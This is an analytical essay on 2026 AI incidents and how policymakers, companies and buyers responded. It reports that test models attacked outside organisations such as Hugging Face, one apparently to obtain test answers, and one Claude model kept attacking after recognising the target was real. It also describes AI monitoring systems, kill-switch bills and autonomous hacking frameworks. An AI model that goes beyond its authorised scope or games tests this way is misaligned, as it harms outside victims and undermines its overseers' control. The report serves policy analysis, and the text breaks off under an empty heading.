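An AI treaty made in a hurry would probably also cover what the parties could check from outside, most obviously large training runs, which are hard to hide. Companies have begun to propose joint limits of their own, but a limit on the size of training runs would leave developers free to look for methods that need less computing power, which are much harder to detect. The treaty would also need the support of generals and security agencies, and the easiest way to get it would be to offer them a bigger budget for the AI the treaty still allowed.

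## After AI models broke into outside companies in July 2026

Game-theory research on AI races relies on hypothetical accidents, but in July 2026 two AI companies reported real ones, in which models being tested attacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The damage was modest, so the response can't show how people would react to a catastrophe, but it is the closest thing so far to a test of how they react to a loss of control.

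Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems over a weekend and accessed some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the models targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test.

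Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked the records of 141,006 of its own tests and found three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed. Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its testers had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models mostly did what the testers asked, but to the wrong targets.

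The main responses, in order, were:

| Date (2026) | Response | Restraint or more AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI gives Hugging Face access to its restricted security models | More AI |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act; Anthropic stops its hacking tests | Restraint |
| 28 July | AI company employees ask for ways to pace AI | Restraint, if it proves necessary |
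| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to stop similar tests | Restraint |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a pause in training and wider monitoring by AI | Both |
| 27 August | More than 100 organisations call for defensive AI | More AI |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | More AI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Restraint |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI's abilities | Restraint |

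### What defenders were told to do

Before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion, Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own computers. Its AI tools had flagged the intrusion, and AI agents had then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job the company thought would normally take days. At the time, it thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, so it probably had a criminal in mind.

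On 21 July, Hugging Face learned that the cause was a leading developer losing control of its own models, not misuse, but its advice did not visibly change. In a statement that OpenAI published, Hugging Face's Clement Delangue said that AI safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A hospital might have been less forgiving than a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply for access to the models whose hacking abilities it restricts. It had already given access to Hugging Face, the company its models broke into, and was helping staff there use the models to improve their defences. The break-in clearly led Hugging Face to use more of OpenAI's models, so this is an example of protective demand, though from only one customer.

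Anthropic's report also contains a cautious version of the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, that the cure for a misbehaving model is a smarter one. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped on its own once it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated cases couldn't establish it. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite, since its prototype was more capable than Sol and did most of the attacking.

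### Pauses and monitoring inside the companies

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the prototype, which it had never meant to release. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

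Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued during the pause. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing power, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to its research probably cost much more.

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and because of evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had played no part in the break-in, so OpenAI might have slowed it even if nothing had gone wrong in July. Still, the pause broke with the recent trend among AI companies, because in February Anthropic had weakened its commitment to stop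 training models that it couldn't control.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more doubtful, noting that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left and that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before the next release.

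OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely. It had concentrated on the training runs and internal agents it considered most dangerous, so some tests were not monitored. The new rules required monitoring for every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools. For Astra, they covered any work with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which alert staff if the danger looks serious. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

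AI does most of this monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A safety measure can therefore raise demand for AI even at a company that is slowing down. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". That again raises the problem of shared faults, although in this case people make the final decision on serious alerts.

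### Asking for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal by AI company employees for the US government's help in pacing AI, appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted to be able to slow AI down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026).

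Amodei could slow Anthropic without the government's help, but like the countries in the game theorists' models, it might then lose to a rival.

The break-in probably did not prompt this appeal. The signatories were worried mainly about competition and about AI speeding up AI research, and collecting more than 1,300 signatures at rival companies probably takes longer than a week. The break-in may still have brought the appeal more signatures and attention.

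Four months later, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

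Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the average improves to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8. The average is a geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses count heavily.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August, so a badly chosen limit could encourage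 some of the work that had worried OpenAI most.

By December two leading rivals were arguing in public about how to pace AI, though they were far from an agreement. Many other things could have influenced the exchange over those four months.

### Congress and the states

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so.

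Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A system that a company offers to others would be covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

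The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the main attacker was a prototype for internal use. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack on an outside company still counts as part of a test, but a bill written for this kind of accident should make that clear.

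Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected to a kill switch, arguing that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He would prefer compulsory monitoring. OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew what they were doing, so monitoring would have been more useful in July than a kill switch.

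The AI Incident Reporting Act could not have been a response to the disclosure, because it was introduced on 25 June, almost four weeks earlier (U.S. Congress, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). It had one Republican sponsor and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). In mid-November a campaigner for AI safety still hoped that the next Congress would take up both bills.

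The Senate did no better. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control instead of the government. Kennedy thought passing an ordinary AI bill before the November elections would be "impossible". A single senator can defeat a unanimous consent request, and the Senate blocked his. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but neither had a timetable for a vote.

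The federal government acted more forcefully before the break-in than after it. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed Sol at the government's request, according to the law professor Kate Klonick in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that President Trump also signed an order that month asking companies to let the government evaluate new models before a wider release. Congress enacted nothing comparable in the four months after July. Restraints on AI were already increasing before the break-in, so the bills that followed are weak evidence that it changed the government's course.

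The elections may matter more. Democrats won both chambers, and on 18 November House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post. He still hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress meets in January, though it remained in committee in late November. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that voters had rejected big technology companies, and cited his group's poll, in which 81 percent wanted candidates who support AI safety. As an advocacy group, the Alliance has an interest in reading the election this way, and voters had many other concerns. Some had also just experienced outages in email, banking and air travel, which officials said were not a coordinated attack.

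Congress could weaken some restraints on AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing frontier AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

State governments moved faster, because their attorneys general can use existing laws. Fifteen of them, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told the company to keep its records and protect whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it can show that it conducts them safely. This would be a real restraint on testing, but OpenAI could go on training more capable models. If it complied for long, it would know less about what those models could do.

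Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI. He accused the company of obstructing his investigation as well as failing to monitor its models (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

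In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI maintains that its own security team noticed the unusual activity. Bonta also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had carelessly tested models it knew were dangerous.

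This is close to what habryka expected in 2022, that people would blame one company for a warning shot and conclude that nothing was wrong with AI in general. Bonta has a legal reason to blame a company, because he can't sue a technology. His case may still make developers more careful, since they could all face similar suits. But a customer who accepts his account has no reason to give up AI and a good reason to look for a more careful supplier.

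### Whether OpenAI turned the failure into publicity

Klonick made a related charge on the legal site Lawfare eight days after the disclosure. She argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and set up its test badly, then described the result as if its models were too capable to contain. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. The help OpenAI offered Hugging Face also made the victim a user of its security models. OpenAI was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to look powerful.

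She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and so helps sell its products. Delangue's reaction fits the description, since he called the attack on his own company "quite mind-blowing".

Klonick criticizes how OpenAI told the story of the break-in afterwards, but she does not accuse the company of staging it. She quotes with approval the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who insisted that the attack "was not a marketing pitch" and insulted anyone who thought otherwise.

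A better reply is that the story hurt OpenAI's business in other ways. OpenAI had to delay research and answer subpoenas, and companies had a reason to doubt that their files were safe with it. Jake Williams of IANS Research asked why any enterprise would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if, as he suspected, its controls had failed. Skill at hacking does little to sell a model that its supplier can't control. OpenAI's later account was also less flattering. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published four weeks after Klonick's article, called the incident a "warning shot", said it should never have happened, and admitted that a team had seen signs of trouble in late May.

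Klonick's argument about the effect on policy is stronger. OpenAI had presented the problem as a machine that was too powerful, for which a kill switch is a suitable remedy. If the problem was instead a careless company, the measures she recommends would work better, such as independent audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders. Most existing and proposed rules don't cover the models that companies use internally, and the break-ins began with such models.

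How people explain the failure also affects demand. People who believe the models are extraordinarily powerful may want to ban them, or to own them before an enemy does, while people who believe OpenAI was careless will probably want neither.

But both descriptions can be true. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against their three victims, while OpenAI's found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI could have been careless with models that really were that capable.

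### New models and the customers who stayed

OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by early November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174, a new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress. A week later Epoch reported that an updated Astra had roughly caught up.

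Companies kept releasing more capable models after the July incidents. This isn't evidence that the incidents increased demand for such models, because OpenAI was already preparing to release Astra before it announced the pause, and Anthropic had probably begun work on Fable 5.2 by then. As with reactors after Chernobyl, there is a delay, though of months instead of years. Any effect of holding back OpenAI's largest training run would appear in a later model than those on sale in November.

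Some sellers expected the break-ins to create demand. By mid-November, CyberScoop had reported that OpenAI was promoting a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, for its safety guardrails as well as its performance. CrowdStrike was buying two firms, Fiddler and Dreadnode, to help its customers monitor and test AI agents.

Customers showed little sign of turning away from AI agents. In September OpenAI began offering personal agents, called Dots, that can send emails and spend money through accounts the user connects. It extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. These releases show OpenAI's confidence more than its customers'. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with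 Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Meta's models had not attacked anyone in July, but people who had come to fear AI agents in general would presumably have avoided Muse too.

Investors also kept spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) adds up the future spending promised by five large technology companies. Some of that money is for leases of up to 30 years, so the total would have changed slowly even if executives had wanted to cut back in July.

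OpenAI's new business could have dipped, as CrowdStrike's did after its outage, without the dip showing in figures like these. Checking this would require comparing OpenAI's new contracts before and after 21 July with those of a developer that had no incident of its own, which rules out Anthropic. The comparison would most likely show a small effect, because CrowdStrike's customers stayed even after it crashed their computers, and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data or its services.

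## After AI-assisted cyberattacks rose in autumn 2026

Unlike the accidental break-ins that came to light in July, the autumn attacks were misuse of AI. Misuse should be the kind of AI harm most likely to lead people to buy more AI, because the victims can blame the attackers instead of the tool.

### How far the attacks rose

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC had only recently become sure of this. On 3 November it had warned that an "unprecedented rise" might be coming, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the software flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Victims can take weeks to notice a break-in, and investigators need more time to work out whether an AI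 agent was involved.

Japan has better numbers. Businesses there report leaks of personal data to a national privacy commission, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the commission's counts of unauthorised access. Daily averages of these counts show how sudden the change was.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
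| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Reports had been rising since the spring, but the daily average in early October was five times September's. The counts include break-ins that had nothing to do with AI, although *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com analysis, says AI tools powered many of the attacks. The counts also depend on when companies file their reports. A company that reads about a competitor's leak may check its own records and find one from August, and a single break-in at a shared supplier could produce dozens of reports. The increase in attacks may therefore have been less than fivefold. But the figures leave out banks and telephone companies, and *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes havoc in South Korea in the same weeks.

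In mid-November the FBI issued an urgent alert about a Chinese tool that automates much of the work of breaking into a network. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reported that attackers had used it dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States. On 5 December, Newsweek reported a further FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Both statements can be true, because a campaign can target a power company without breaching it, but two years now looks like an overestimate.

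### Attack tools that began as defensive ones

The Chinese tool, Artex, is one of several that the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These frameworks connect an AI model to hacking software, keep track of what the model has tried and determine when to involve a person. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists five others that the NCSC named and reports that the FBI had found criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex.

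Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said the attackers needed little skill. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, somebody chose the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without saying where to look or how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database. Loui said dozens of groups were handing more of their decisions to agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Many of them used older open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

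According to the NCSC, developers originally designed this software for red teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. So earlier demand for protection helped produce the technology implicated in the autumn attacks. A bank that responds by buying an AI agent to test its defences gets something very similar to what the attackers used. The purchase may be good for the bank, but if the money pays for better versions that anyone can download, future attackers will benefit too.

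### Old weaknesses and old advice

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. It did not tell organisations to use AI to defend against AI attacks. The frameworks are easy to detect because they generate a lot of activity as they try one way in after another, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

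This weakens the argument that only AI can defend against AI. If a hospital could have kept the attackers out by installing updates and removing old passwords, it didn't need an AI agent to stop them. The agency blamed years of "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience, which would mean more spending on security but not necessarily on AI.

However, AI shortens the time a company can neglect its security without consequences. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. A large organisation may have thousands of such keys, and its staff may need AI to find them all before an attacker does. Good practice would then include some use of AI, though the NCSC's advice doesn't depend on it.

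David Chismon, one of the three officials who wrote the November statement, had already warned against relying on automated defence. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers because systems that defend a network by themselves were not mature enough to depend on. An attacker's agent can fail repeatedly with little consequence, but a defender's agent that disconnects the wrong server may stop a hospital from treating patients. Chismon expected attacks to increase because of this imbalance, and they did within weeks.

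### What two senators asked for

American politicians were keener on AI defence. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI. The senators argued that AI was finding weaknesses and helping attackers exploit them faster than many organisations could respond. They cited the intrusions in Japan and complaints from banks that could not tell whether an AI agent looking at an account was working for the customer or for a thief.

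Greig and Smalley report these requests:

- The task force should speed up the development and deployment of defensive AI tools.
- The tools should look for weaknesses continuously, write and test repairs, and block attacks before they spread.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, should get banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies to adopt the tools faster.
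- Clayton should launch a "national cyber defense grand challenge" to show how much AI can shorten the time between finding a serious flaw and protecting people from it.
- The task force should set security standards for AI agents that act on their own.
- It should call a meeting of AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, CISA and the government's standards institute.

Most of these requests respond directly to attacks by people using AI by asking for wider use of AI, rather than stronger models. The senators believed the United States already had the expertise and lacked only a national strategy for using it. The standards for agents come closest to restraint, and they would probably make agents safer to buy. The senators complained that attackers were using Chinese models, but none of these requests would restrict the models themselves.

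The senators' own account of the problem also gives a reason to doubt their remedy. They noted that organisations can take weeks or months to test a repair and install it on systems that depend on one another. A tool that finds more flaws would add to the repairs waiting to be tested and installed unless it also made testing faster, which is presumably why the senators asked for tools that do both.

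The two senators' letter is good evidence of what a worried politician in either party thinks of asking for, but it doesn't commit anyone to spend money, so it doesn't show what the government will buy. Clayton had not commented on the letter by the next day, although he had been saying publicly that institutions needed AI to find and repair flaws. He had also been blaming hurried repairs for a recent series of outages.

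### NATO's tenfold increase

In December, DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that NATO was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said that its cyberdefense spending had risen tenfold. He also said that AI could cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers from years to hours or even minutes.

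NATO's yearly spending rose from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), which gives no starting year. Even after a tenfold increase, this is a modest sum for an alliance of 32 countries. A company with more than $10 billion in revenue typically spends over $30 million a year on security, so ten such companies together spend at least $300 million.

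Most of the increase probably came before the autumn. Governments rarely agree to multiply a joint budget by ten within two months, and Ellermann-Kingombe gave threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one reason for the increase. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have been reason enough to spend more on cyberdefence even if AI could not hack. The figure also covers all cyberdefence, so it doesn't show how much went to AI.

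A smaller purchase fits the pattern better. In November OpenAI announced that it would work with NATO under a programme called Daybreak, which uses frontier models to find flaws, analyse threats and respond to incidents faster. Four months earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. NATO insisted that people must stay in control of AI systems, but evidently did not think the July break-in disqualified OpenAI. NATO was also worried about its dependence on civilian technology, which Daybreak increases. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reported that the alliance's ability to communicate and move forces relies increasingly on commercial systems outside military control.

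### Company budgets before the worst of the attacks

The best figures on company spending come from the IANS and Artico Search survey of chief information security officers. About seven in ten said AI was their top priority for new security spending, Jones reported on 15 September. They wanted it mainly to automate security work and to control who or what can log in to their systems. Yet total security budgets grew by only 5 percent, compared with 4 percent a year earlier. SecurityInfoWatch's headline, *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026), makes the same contrast.

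For a company that had been spending $30 million a year on security, 5 percent growth adds $1.5 million, which is $300,000 more than growth at the previous year's rate would have added. That difference is 1 percent of the budget. Even if the company spent the full $1.5 million on AI, it would be shifting only a small part of its security spending to AI unless it also cut something else. The survey also counted priorities instead of dollars, so a security chief with little new money could rank AI first and still spend little more on it.

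Some of the shift may reflect how companies label their spending. IANS researchers said that sellers were adding AI features to their products to profit from the hype and were flooding security teams with tools. A company that renews its firewall contract and gets an AI assistant included might count the purchase as AI spending, even if it didn't want the assistant.

By contrast, Holmes reported in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, published by The Information, that the hacking threat was driving budgets sharply upward and changing what companies bought. Large companies had significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect flaws and on systems that monitor how employees use AI.

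Both accounts could be right. The IANS survey includes companies with less than $100 million in revenue and security budgets of about $1 million, while Holmes describes buyers at big companies, which have more to lose and more money to spend. Companies also tend to plan more spending than they carry out. The security chiefs answered IANS before October, so their 5 percent is best read as a baseline. If they report 15 percent growth next September, the attacks will be the obvious explanation. For now, the survey shows companies moving money towards AI because they feared attacks that mostly hadn't happened yet.

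British officials had also noticed that, by late September, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for months, while attacks had shown no comparable rise. In October alone, the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core. AI had helped find and fix flaws faster than ever, so demand for AI defence was well above its old trend before the crisis began.

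### Responders with no time to spare

The attacks did cause a clear surge in demand for human incident responders. An organisation that discovers intruders on its network usually calls an incident response firm, whose specialists work out what happened and get the systems running again. Hogg (2026) reports in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* that Greg Davison spent a weekend in mid-November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the response firms he rang for help had no capacity left.

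Reuters then surveyed 16 security companies, which reported that breaches had risen by between 30 and 100 percent. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some were turning victims away. Kobie opens by saying that breaches have doubled, but that is the top of the range, and not all the companies agreed that they were struggling. The sample was also small. Still, a company that turns away paying customers gives up money, so its claim to be overwhelmed is more believable than an ordinary warning from a seller.

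A fairly small rise in attacks can cause a shortage of investigators. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a month and normally gets 90. If cases rise by 30 percent, it gets 117 and has to refuse 17. It can't hire experienced investigators within days, but it can run more copies of an AI agent that reads logs, as Hugging Face did in July. The shortage could therefore raise demand for AI even among victims who would have preferred a person. If the shortage lasts until response firms have rebuilt their work around agents, the demand may continue afterward, much as remote work did.

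CrowdStrike's latest results, for the quarter to October, give an early hint of how buyers responded. The company added $419 million in net new recurring revenue, 58 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. But in the quarter to July, before the attacks rose, year-over-year growth was already 51 percent. At that rate, CrowdStrike would have added about $399 million in the quarter to October. The remaining $20 million is roughly the most that the early attacks could have contributed if nothing else had changed. Large security contracts often take months to sign, so the quarter to January will be a much better test.

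### Restrictions and caution

The US government had shown in June that it could restrict AI quickly. Its export controls kept Anthropic's strongest models off the market for 18 days, until 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. It also let only a small group of approved American firms use OpenAI's latest model. These measures were far stronger than anything in the senators' letter, but they were a response to fears about what the models could do, not to the autumn attacks, which began more than two months after Anthropic's models came back.

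Bringing such controls back would not have affected most of the autumn attackers, who the NCSC said were using cheap open-weight models or buying access to company-run models from illegal resellers. Developers can close the resellers' accounts, but they cannot cut off access to open-weight models. A government could ban its contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, but criminals would ignore the ban, and defenders would lose tools like the one that helped Hugging Face when American models refused.

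Before the autumn, the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners had also published guidance urging organisations to be careful with their own agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported. The agencies warned that agents often get too much access to an organisation's data and tools, behave unpredictably, and can act faster than anyone can review. A company that followed this advice would probably use fewer agents, or at least give them less to do. A bank that can't tell a legitimate agent from a rogue one also has good reason to block both.

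This caution can turn into demand for AI, as it did when OpenAI stepped up its monitoring after July. The monitoring systems that Holmes describes exist because employers are nervous about how their staff use AI, and some of these systems use AI themselves. The IANS respondents also want to control who can log in partly because of agents. An employer that spends $200,000 on monitoring has become more careful, but the monitoring also makes it easier to let 5,000 employees keep using AI.

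Governments that wanted to act fast did not always ask for AI. By mid-October, members of Japan's governing party were speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026), and a senior politician's usual promises of vigilance were plainly not going to be enough. On 30 October the government promised a package of emergency measures. Such a package could pay for AI tools, more inspectors or replacements for old computers, but only spending on AI tools would mean that the crisis had raised demand for the technology implicated in it.

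### Which response was larger

By early December, expanding the use of AI appeared to be a more common response to the attacks than cutting back. Security chiefs ranked AI first for new spending, NATO signed a deal with OpenAI, and two senators wanted AI in every bank and hospital. But purchases are easier to detect than cutbacks, because they show up in sellers' published revenue, while companies seldom disclose that they have taken an AI agent off their network. Thousands of cutbacks in October could have gone unreported.

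It is harder to say that more AI was the faster response to the attacks, because so much of the move to AI came before they began. The shift in spending dates from September or earlier. The record repairs date from the summer, when the main influence was warnings about what new models could do. Victims' first response to the attacks was to call for human help. The senators' letter came about ten weeks after the rise began, and CrowdStrike's extra growth was small.

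The attacks also left people who favour restraint with very little they could act against. After the July break-ins, California could sue OpenAI, and 15 attorneys general could tell it to stop its tests. The autumn attackers were mostly anonymous or abroad. Many of them ran models that nobody could withdraw, using software that security professionals had designed to make networks safer.

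## Whether defence requires more capable AI

Many of the criminals behind the autumn attacks used older models. If attackers can do a lot of damage without the newest AI, defenders may be able to stop them without it too. After a disaster, a government could pay to run existing models in every hospital and water company without paying to build stronger ones. It would need stronger models only if defence kept failing without them.

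Whether it would fail depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to prevent the attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, then considered what better AI would change in each. These are eight of the 18:

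| Argument | Side it favours | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders decide how to set up their systems | Defenders | Small organisations could set theirs up as well as big companies do |
| Defenders can run powerful computers on site | Defenders | They could use stronger models than an intruder can run unnoticed |
| Attackers must get past every layer of defence | Defenders | AI can watch more layers, but attackers can test them more often |
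| Attacks take time to prepare | Defenders | AI speeds up slow steps, such as working out how a program functions |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | More attempts bring more successes unless defences improve to match |
| Defence has to be reliable | Attackers | AI could test repairs before anyone installs them |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attackers | Attackers can adopt a new model while a ministry waits for approval |
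| Many programs share the same weaknesses | Attackers | AI that writes much of the world's code could repeat one mistake everywhere |

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that computer security has too many sides for a single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warned that frontier AI might favour attackers, partly because the best models are becoming expensive to run. An article in Lawfare argued that AI would make the least difference when state hackers attack large organisations, because a large network gives defensive AI more data to learn from. Its evidence ended in early 2025, before the attacks that Anthropic and the NCSC reported.

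Lohn's assessment seems to have shifted during 2025. In his May policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he thought layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign run mostly by Claude, he was warning that such attackers could break down layered defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

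### How much a stronger defender gains

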